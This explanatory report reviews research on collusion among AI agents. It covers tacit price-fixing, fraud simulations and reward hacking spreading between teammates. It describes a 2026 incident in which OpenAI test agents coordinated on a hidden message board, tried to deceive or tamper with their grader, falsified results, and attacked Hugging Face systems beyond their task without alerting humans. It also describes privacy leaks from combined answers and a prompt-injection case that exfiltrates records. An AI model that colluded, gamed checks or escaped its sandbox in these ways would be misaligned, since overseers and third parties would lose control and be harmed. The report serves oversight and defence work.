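Keppo and colleagues studied what breaks collusion. Their agents mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. The researchers gave each agent its own sales and profits, and usually its rivals' past prices. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit. Two impatient agents charged roughly the competitive price, and two patient ones charged 22% more.

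The effect of adding patient sellers differed from the prediction of the simple arithmetic:

| Sellers | Weight on the future needed in the £16 example | Price above the competitive level in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 22% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 36% |
| 4 | 3/4 | 11% |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3% |

The required weight rises slowly, but the measured effect first grows and then almost disappears. The growth may partly reflect that prices had more room to rise. In Lee's market, the cartel price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. The later drop seems more likely to come from five sellers struggling to find a common price in the time they had than from impatience alone, since the prompts made all the sellers patient. Keppo and colleagues found that agreement took longer with each extra seller, and with five it had not emerged by the end of the experiment.

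Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when a patient agent faced an impatient one, and 7% above it when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices. The second result is expected if collusion depends on noticing when a rival cheats. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices were 2% or 8% above the competitive level, depending on whether the program was still learning.

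A difference in size between the models had almost no effect. A larger and a smaller version together charged 21% more than the competitive price. The larger one led and the smaller one followed, which fits Lee's finding that different models can settle into these roles.

These results don't establish a safe number of sellers. Four Claude sellers in Lee's market came close to cartel profits, and in Anthropic's game, groups of three to eight agents colluded when they could talk. Talking solves the problem of finding a common price, because one agent can propose it.

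How a company connects the model to its shop can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues tested markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer, as in the £16 example. Most older pricing programs end up charging close to cost in such markets. Two language-model agents could keep prices well above cost when each set a new price every round and read a raw list of past prices, including its rival's. Two agents moved towards the competitive price when they instead updated only every 25 rounds, read a summary of past results, and gave probabilities from which ordinary software drew the prices. An auditor who inspected only the model and its prompt could therefore approve a system that keeps prices high.

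*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025) also reports tacit collusion among seller agents. The project page adds little evidence, because it gives the collusion rate as three trials in five in one place and one in three in another. The agent remark quoted beside the higher figure is about sharing cheap computing hours, not about prices.

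### Talk without action

High prices and private messages are two kinds of evidence for collusion. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework first released in February, measures both what agents write to each other and what they then do. A later version of the paper cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to study collusion through message boards.

The agents in these tests are supposed to work as one team. In one task, each agent represents a software engineer and picks a job from a list. The team scores points for finishing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes a job that doesn't suit its skills or two agents take the same one. The agents discuss the jobs in a public channel before choosing. Other tasks involve moving patients through hospitals and scheduling meetings.

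To see whether a pair of agents has gained at the others' expense, the researchers calculate each agent's regret. This is the best score the agent could have earned, given what everyone else chose, minus the score it did earn. They then define

$$\text{coalition advantage} = \text{average regret of the others} - \text{average regret of the pair}.$$

If the two agents in the pair each fall one point short of their best available score, and the other four fall four points short on average, the advantage is 4 − 1 = 3. A separate model, GPT-5.4, rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. To check these ratings, three people also rated 36 conversations. The model agreed with their consensus about as well as one person agreed with the other two.

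The main experiment gave a private channel to two agents chosen at random. The prompts didn't hint at collusion or present the channel as special. The researchers ran each of 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the channel.

The channel affected what agents said more reliably than what they did. The collusion rating rose by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper", meaning that agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan.

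The paper's abstract nevertheless states that most models tend to collude when they have the channel. This claim seems to rest on the 11 of 19 models whose coalition advantage went up at all. If the channel had no effect, about half would go up by chance. An appendix gives a more cautious reading, in which the unprompted behaviour is mainly a matter of communication.

Even "collusion on paper" may be too strong a term for what the agents did without prompting. A rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and the average rating rose by only half a point. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, one agent tells another which job it wants, suggests what the other might take, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Coordinating like this is the task they were given, and it would be collusion only if it left the rest of the team worse off or broke a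 rule against private planning.

The gap is more convincing in the runs where researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint score. The collusion rating rose by at least a point in 15 of the 19 models, and coalition advantage also rose in 15. Some pairs still failed. Agents running on Kimi K2, for example, planned to collude but didn't take the better jobs available to them. Letting them choose first made little difference, so the obstacle seems to have been poor coordination. If so, more capable models might close the gap, and owners shouldn't rely on it as lasting protection.

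One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show the effect in its actions. When the researchers reran it on 50 versions of the task, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its first result was high, which makes a false positive more likely, and they call the finding exploratory.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra conversation. Two agents with a second channel have more chances to coordinate, whether or not anyone else can read it. Giving another pair a second channel that everyone can read would show how much of the effect comes from secrecy.

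A pair's success also depended on its position in the team and its instructions. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent controlling the supply of shared resources achieved their aims much more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments, which had fewer ways to affect other agents. In the software task, instructions to deceive the other agents worked less well than a plain instruction to maximise the pair's score.

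### When an attacker supplies the goal

Collusion is easier to produce when somebody asks for it. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 agents acting as ordinary users and ten acting as fraudsters. A prompt told the fraudsters to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, but they could decide how to do it and whether to work together.

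A typical fraud began with a public post, such as a fake investment offer. The fraudster then moved to private messages, built trust and asked for money. Accomplices could help by commenting on the post to make it look popular, sharing information about a target, or contacting the same user from a second account.

To measure what cooperation added, the researchers ran the simulation with and without a private channel between the fraudsters, who all ran on DeepSeek-R1:

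| | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No private channel | 17% | 35% |
| Private channel | 41% | 60% |

The channel more than doubled the number of victims, raising the share of users defrauded by 24 percentage points. For fraudsters running on a different model, DeepSeek-V3, the paper reports shares between 11% and 18% in what appear to be nearly identical settings. A change of a few points therefore means little, but the increase with the channel was much larger than that.

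Persuasive private messages alone weren't enough to defraud many users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 64% of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but defrauded only 17% of users. The DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters posted and commented far more, so more users saw their offers. They also worked together more often. In the simulation, 41% of users heard privately from at least two DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3.

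Almost none of the models refused to take part. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the others, refused only 0.3% of the time. Ren and colleagues conclude that training models to refuse harmful questions in a chat hadn't prepared them to refuse to carry out a fraud over many small steps. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

The victims were also models, and fairly weak ones. DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 11% of users running on Qwen 2.5 32B, but 1% of users running on DeepSeek-V3. The 41% therefore doesn't predict how many people, or how many current agents, would fall for such a scheme. The study better supports the narrower claim that a group with a harmful goal gets more done when its members can plan in private.

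### Why divided logs hide collusion

The researchers in all these experiments could read every message and price. When agents belong to different firms, each firm sees only its own part of the traffic. Ko and colleagues argue that existing defences depend on one overseer who can collect or replay all of it.

The problem is smaller when two agents collude in plain words against one of their owners. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the procurement agent faster deliveries in return for unnecessary orders. That message is also in the buyer's log, so the buyer can find it by checking the log, without anyone else's help.

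Collusion is much harder to detect when the victim doesn't own any of the agents involved. Suppose two suppliers, North and South, sell valves to two manufacturers, Ash and Birch. Competition would bring the price down to £42. Instead, the suppliers' agents divide the customers between them, each quoting £48 to the customer it wants and £52 to the one it leaves to the other supplier.

| Whose log | What it contains | The innocent explanation |
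|---|---|---|
| Ash | North quoted £48; South quoted £52 | North is cheaper |
| Birch | North quoted £52; South quoted £48 | South is cheaper |
| North | Quoted £48 to Ash and £52 to Birch | Birch costs more to serve |
| South | Quoted £52 to Ash and £48 to Birch | Ash costs more to serve |

Each manufacturer believes it compared two offers and chose the better one. Only someone with several of these logs would notice that each supplier's prices are high exactly where the other's are low. The suppliers hold half the evidence but have little reason to share it, because they profit from the arrangement. Ash and Birch could compare their quotations, but they may be competitors, and their contracts may forbid it.

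Market division of this kind has appeared in an experiment. Lee describes work by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by GPT models each sold two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply.

Even all four logs wouldn't prove that North and South had colluded. North's warehouse might be next door to Ash, in which case £48 and £52 could be honest prices. An investigator would also need each supplier's costs, which firms guard closely. If the collusion is tacit, there are no incriminating messages to find. Models might also use hidden signals, which evaluations have studied, so even a complete record of messages may not reveal every agreement.

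An experiment with a single overseer shows what oversight is lost when logs are divided. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents running on GPT-5.4 mini to collude, then added a monitor that read their private channel and reported any secret planning to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs, coalition advantage fell from about 3.8 to 0.4. The monitor worked because it could read the private channel and already knew which agents to watch, advantages that Ash and Birch lack.

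### How much the experiments supply

A sceptic could reply that these agents colluded because researchers gave them everything they needed. Most of the experiments supply a motive, a way to coordinate, or several copies of one model:

| Experiment | Motive in the prompt | Way to coordinate | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pricing game | Maximise own profit | Private channel, or a public board of prices | Not named |
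| Lee | Maximise long-run profit | Past prices of all sellers | One, two or four different models |
| Keppo and colleagues | Maximise profit, looking far ahead or not | Past prices, with less access for some agents | Mostly copies of one model |
| Nakamura and colleagues, unprompted test | Help the whole team | Private channel for two agents | Copies of one model |
| Ren and colleagues | Defraud as many users as possible | Public posts, with or without a private channel | Copies of one model for the fraudsters |

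The reply is strongest against the fraud study. Its fraudsters were given the harmful goal in their prompt, so their behaviour isn't evidence that agents drift into fraud on their own. The reply is also strong against any claim that a private channel is enough to corrupt a team, since the channel gave the pair no reliable gain in the unprompted test.

It is weaker against the pricing results. Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Keppo and colleagues all found high prices without a private channel. Lee's mixed markets show that identical models weren't necessary either. The sellers did need some information about each other's prices, but many real shops publish theirs.

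The agents' motive is realistic, because a real shop would probably also tell its agent to maximise profit. But a real owner might add that the agent must obey competition law, which Lee's prompt doesn't mention. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5 mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. The prompts also tell agents how far ahead to look, and two impatient agents didn't raise prices at all. A shop that judges its agent on this week's sales might therefore get less collusion than one that asks for long-run profit, even if neither shop has thought about collusion.

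The sceptic can also question whether high prices show coordination. Lee cites research on older pricing programs in which prices stayed high only because the programs hadn't tried enough alternatives. Something similar could happen with a language model that starts with a high price and rarely experiments. The GPT-5 nano sellers give another reason for caution, since their prices drifted up without earning them a cartel's profits. The agents' explanations don't resolve the question. Many of them mention price wars, but the models were trained on economics textbooks and may be repeating a familiar argument, and Lee points out that a model's stated reasons need not match what produced its choice.

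Language models have been setting prices for too short a time to produce much public data from real markets, according to Keppo and colleagues. The nearest comparison comes from older pricing software in German petrol stations. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) looked at places with only two rival stations and found that profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

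## What did the unsanctioned coordination of agents in 2026 show?

In most collusion experiments, researchers supplied the channel or the market. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created their own channel during a test that each should have taken alone, and used it to organise an attack on another company.

OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called the flag, as proof. Some of the agents found one another, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

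Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. Using it counted as collusion even for agents that didn't join the attack, because OpenAI meant the agents to work independently.

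### From a request for help to an attack

- On 8 July, an agent decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. It may well have been right, because the makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs don't give up the flag through the specified flaw. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- By 9 July, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. However, they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive the grader or tamper with it. One agent with a large budget organised much of this work and handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board.
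- On 11 July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another agent confirmed it on the board. Hundreds dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack.
- Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

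The grader that the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's setup checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed on 9 July by handing it in. In another case of similar agents making the same mistake, they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from a paper about the benchmark, and talking to one another didn't correct it.

The mistake also helps explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment and 21 wanted to help other agents. Many agents had several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classification in detail.

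Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some saw no way to reach a person, or thought reporting wasn't their task. Others raised the problem on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

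Agents on the board sometimes restrained each other too. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent, which was probably taking part in the attack, objected that the email would manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motives. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, but only six days at OpenAI. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' reading and can't rule out deliberate deception. At least 96 transcripts also contained results that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small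 test. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators say their text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The idea kept coming back

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the July board existed. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier board, and this erased its messages. New agents had built another board by 8 July. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier.

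Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The repeated reinvention also suggests that individual agents already tended to look for one another, because a newly started agent could not have learned to do so from a board that no longer existed.

Agents from another developer have behaved similarly. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during cybersecurity tests by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

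Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The meeting place was also public, so agents with other owners could have found it.

### Did the group make its members behave worse?

Anderson thinks the group made the agents' individual failings worse. His evidence includes the sharing of exploits mentioned earlier and the fact that agents cited their peers to justify continuing.

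The investigators found a clear example of an ability that only a group could have. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so the agent can't watch the grader work. Some agents arranged for a message about the grader to reach the board after they had finished. This could not help the sender and risked spoiling its own result, but it gave the remaining agents information that none of them could have collected alone.

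Training may also have contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Some of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote fits this explanation. When other agents asked one agent to sacrifice its own task, it wrote, "We should obey collective." Another had a very large budget left but gave up its chance of success after others pressed it to run an experiment for them. Nobody has yet compared these agents with otherwise identical ones without this training.

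The test conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and reduced the models' tendency to refuse cybersecurity requests. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was for internal use only. The company also maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. These are good reasons to expect fewer such attacks from ordinary products, but they don't settle whether the agents influenced one another, because the agents that never found the board worked under the same reduced safeguards.

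Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so cheating among agents on the board may not show that the messages influenced them. Suppose that 1,200 of 20,000 agents would have cheated anyway, and that only those 1,200 looked where the board was. Every agent on the board would then be a cheat and every other agent would be honest, even if no message had changed any agent's behaviour.

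Selection can't easily explain the attack on Hugging Face, though. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, so something must have changed after they arrived. They may have followed their peers' example, or they may have just learned that someone had found a method that worked. An agent already inclined to cheat would have reason to adopt a better method regardless of the others' opinions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need an experiment in which they control what each agent sees.

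### Teammates who change their minds

Check Point, a security software company, ran such an experiment, which Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The company placed one agent in a simulated finance team. The agent had to write a report, but its instructions barred it from the folder that held a file it needed. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates that the researchers had written as if they came from ten teammates.

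In the main test, some teammates first agreed to obey the rule, then announced that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

Direct urging had the opposite effect, making the agent less likely to break the rule. In a separate series, the agent broke it 33% of the time without any pressure. This fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits of breaking it outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one of them asked the agent to return a favour. Perhaps agents recognise an attack more easily when teammates argue for breaking a rule than when a teammate changes its behaviour.

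In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. It usually gave no explanation, and when it did, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had ended. The agent may therefore have taken the reversals as evidence that the message was true. That would be a factual mistake rather than a wish to conform, though the folder would be open in either case.

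Laurmaa works for Check Point, and his article ends by recommending its products. The company tested one unnamed model and adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time. An agent that starts at that rate is probably unusually easy to sway.

### Copying a cheat that passed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which appeared in November, reports a much larger set of experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether the checking software had accepted them.

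Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because it comes from live teams, where what an agent saw depended on how its teammates had handled the problem. In the first round, before agents had seen any of their teammates' work, 33% cheated, so the 4% may come partly from problems that tempted few agents to cheat.

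Vaid also ran a cleaner test, in which he set the number of accepted cheats that each agent saw:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example had a large effect on all three models. To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same code but changed what was recorded about it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore affects copying, but the example also shows agents how to pass, and most still used it after the approval was reversed.

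In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. It's hard to tell how many of the 59 were copying, because the rate of cheating without any example ranged from almost nothing to 44% across experiments. Much of that variation came from the instructions. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. An owner who describes the grading badly can apparently cause much of the cheating before any teammate sets an example.

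As in Check Point's experiment, encouragement had little effect. When the cheating agent recommended its method in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. A warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18. The warning was much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat, in which case 82% of agents still cheated. On the board at OpenAI, the agent that wanted to send an email asked first and met an objection before anybody had shown that sending one worked, but the attack on Hugging Face had already succeeded when most agents heard of it.

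Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads may depend on the problem.

### When a teammate's example hardly matters

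*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), from the same month, found a much smaller effect. The study put 1,260 agents in teams of three and added a scripted fourth member to each team. The programming tasks again contained a faulty test. The fourth member announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the fault, or said nothing. Each agent had a different task, so there was no code to copy.

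| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 56% | 63% | 66% |

The overall rise from 63% to 66% combines a large effect on DeepSeek with no effect on the models that always or never cheated. Most agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had written the expected answer into their code before the teammate sent its message, and none of them read it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on Sol. This gives some support to the suspicion that those agents were ready to cheat before they met any other agents, though the tasks were very different.

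Differences in the instructions probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. Vaid explicitly forbade code that singled out particular tests, while Ozer and colleagues forbade only changes to the test file and told agents that they had already failed three times. Ozer and colleagues' agents cheated so often without encouragement that a bad example could do little to raise the rate. There was more room to lower it, and a good example reduced it from 63% to 56%.

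Some agents also used their teammates' cheating to justify their own. Among agents that cheated, 14% called it normal practice after hearing from a cheating teammate, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. One wrote that "the team norm" was to cheat on faulty tests. Most gave no such explanation, so an owner who reads only an agent's stated reasons would often miss the teammate's influence, as Check Point also found.

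Not all agents seem to stay silent as the ones at OpenAI did. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, the two Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in at most 20%. These agents had to write a report to a user, whereas at least one agent in the Hugging Face attack noted that it had no user to notify. A clear place to report may therefore help, but only if the model is inclined to use it.

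These results don't support a fixed ranking of developers. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either study, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Agents with the same owner

The agents at OpenAI had unusually good conditions for cooperation. Nearly all ran on the same model and were trying to get past the same grader, and one agent's success didn't harm the others. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because both writer and reader were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The agents in the valve order would have less in common, and the buyer's agent would have a reason to distrust a supplier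 that offered to help.

The nearest evidence on more varied groups comes from 60 extra teams in which Ozer and colleagues combined models from three developers. Of the 60 agents in each condition, 36 cheated with a silent teammate, 39 with an honest one and 43 with a cheating one. A difference of seven agents is too small to establish an effect, and the researchers present the figures only as descriptive. One experimenter also wrote all the agents' instructions, so the teams mixed developers but not owners.

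Trust became a problem even among the agents at OpenAI, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages digitally. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents with different owners would also have difficulty knowing who sent a message, and would have more reason to exploit that.

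Reconstructing the events would also have been harder if the 1,200 agents had belonged to many companies, because the transcripts would have been split up like the logs in the valve order. OpenAI owned every agent on the board and could hand over their messages and private reasoning, but the investigators still needed three visits and about $400,000 in computing credits to understand six days of activity.

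## How does information leak or lose its origin between organisations?

When agents have different owners, information passes into systems that its original owner can't inspect. Answers that are harmless separately can then together reveal a secret, a claim can lose the record of where it came from, and encryption can prevent anyone from vouching for a result. Researchers have measured leaks from combined answers in simulations, as well as how often summaries drop a warning that a claim is unverified. The conflict between encryption and integrity has so far been illustrated only by an invented example, though there are recent figures for the overhead of one possible remedy.

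### Two answers that each obey the rules

Ko and colleagues imagine an outside contractor who questions two of a company's agents. Company policy forbids revealing anyone's salary but allows statistical summaries.

1. The contractor asks the payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department. The agent answers with a figure, say £140,000, and names nobody.
2. The contractor asks the human-resources agent who the highest-paid person in that department is. The agent answers with a name, say Maria, and gives no figure.
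3. The contractor now knows that Maria earns £140,000.

Access rules can keep the contractor out of the salary table, but the contractor doesn't need to open it, because agents with access answer questions about it. A filter on single messages could block any message with both a name and a salary, but neither answer contains both. Even a filter that checked everything the contractor had asked one agent would miss the leak, because the other half of the information is in a conversation with another agent.

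The payroll agent could stop this particular trick by refusing to give a group's highest salary, which always belongs to somebody, and offering only averages over ten or more people. But two averages can still reveal one person's salary. Suppose eleven people earn £60,000 on average in May, and the ten who remain in June earn £58,000 on average. The totals are £660,000 and £580,000, so the person who left earned £80,000, if nobody else's pay changed. Any agent that can identify who left can then link that salary to a name.

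A company that runs both agents can keep a joint record of the contractor's questions, but if an outside firm runs the payroll, each firm has only part of the record. Ko and colleagues propose that each organisation check whole sessions rather than single messages, but they acknowledge that information can still leak even when every answer complies with policy.

A single agent can also leak information by combining what several tools return. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), an agent running on Qwen3-32B inferred from two sources that a person had a criminal-justice record, and reported it although the task didn't require it. GPT-5.4 saw the same evidence but left the record out. A careful model can therefore avoid some of these leaks when it sees all the relevant information, but neither agent in the salary example does.

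### How well agents notice a dangerous combination

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests agents that each hold only part of the information. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. A questioner who asks all three can learn that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that he is worried about his heart.

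The 119 scenarios included some combinations that revealed a secret and others that gave a harmless result, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. The questioner ran on Qwen3-32B and received a correct plan of what to ask, so the results approximate the worst case and don't show how often an attacker would find such a plan unaided.

The first figure in each cell is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to learn the secret. The second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

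| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31%, 69% | 34%, 66% | 71%, 64% |
| Estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted | 89%, 57% | 97%, 53% | 94%, 62% |
| Voted several times alone, refusing if any vote was to refuse | 97%, 57% | 93%, 61% | 81%, 66% |
| Shared their histories and voted together | 87%, 70% | 90%, 70% | 88%, 66% |

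Qwen and Gemini couldn't tell the two kinds of scenario apart using step-by-step reasoning alone. Qwen let 69% of harmless questioners succeed, and the same share of the others.

About a third of the harmless questions already failed in that condition, so the harm from a defence is any further fall in their success rate. Estimating the questioner's aims lowered it by about 12 percentage points on Qwen, 13 on Gemini and 2 on GPT-5. When the agents voted together, it rose by one to four points, which could be chance with so few scenarios. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive question with a harmless one. No defence reliably led the agents to handle both correctly, and the best result was 62% of pairs.

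The joint vote has the best balance on two of the three models, but it requires the agents to pool their histories of questions and answers. The salary company and its payroll contractor may be unable to pool theirs, for the same reasons that firms don't share logs. An agent that votes alone doesn't need anyone else's history, though on Qwen voting alone lost about as many harmless answers as estimating the questioner's aims did.

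All the defences in the last three rows also had a list of which pieces would be sensitive in combination. A payroll firm would rarely have such a list, because it doesn't know everything its clients' other agents will reveal, so these results probably show the defences at their best. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that existing defences offer no guarantee against small disclosures building up along a chain of agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, considers leaks by combination the outcome that controls on single steps address least.

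### A clean answer after a leaky conversation

A company that checks only its agents' final answers to users can miss information the agents pass to each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

They then built 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran them on five models, with one agent and with a pair. A typical task came with 29 private fields but needed only three. A run counted as a leak if any of the other fields appeared, even in paraphrase.

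| Where unnecessary private data appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 47% |
| Messages between the two agents | 69% |

The pairs of agents leaked less in their final answers than the single agents did, but exposed more data overall. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked in the internal messages or memory but not in the final answer. The paper describes this figure as the share of violations that a check of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Such a check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

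In most of these "leaks", agents overshared data inside one system and no outsider saw it. El Yagoubi and colleagues say this isn't the same as a breach, although privacy laws may still forbid it. The distinction matters less when the second agent belongs to an insurer or a supplier, because the same message then gives the data to another company. The study's closest test of that case is a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, in which agents sent unnecessary private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of tasks.

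Messages between agents leaked information in 69% of runs without an attack and 66% of runs with the strongest kind, so attacks made almost no difference. The paper attributes the gap between its main result and a smaller test of four agent frameworks, where 28% to 35% of runs leaked, to attacks, but its own breakdown contradicts this. The agents seem to overshare by default, and the rate depends heavily on the model, from 28% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96% with Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

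In a separate test, filtering the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prototype that also masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That is a modest loss, but the prototype had the required fields for each task specified in advance. When the researchers blocked all sensitive data between agents, only 35% to 65% of tasks succeeded.

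*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attacker could get private data out of a system in which an orchestrator directed two agents, one that searched a staff database and one that sent emails. The database agent could open private records only when the person asking had permission. The attacker, who had no permission, placed hostile text in a public record. When an authorised colleague later asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the text and fetched private records using the colleague's access. The orchestrator then had the email agent send them to the attacker.

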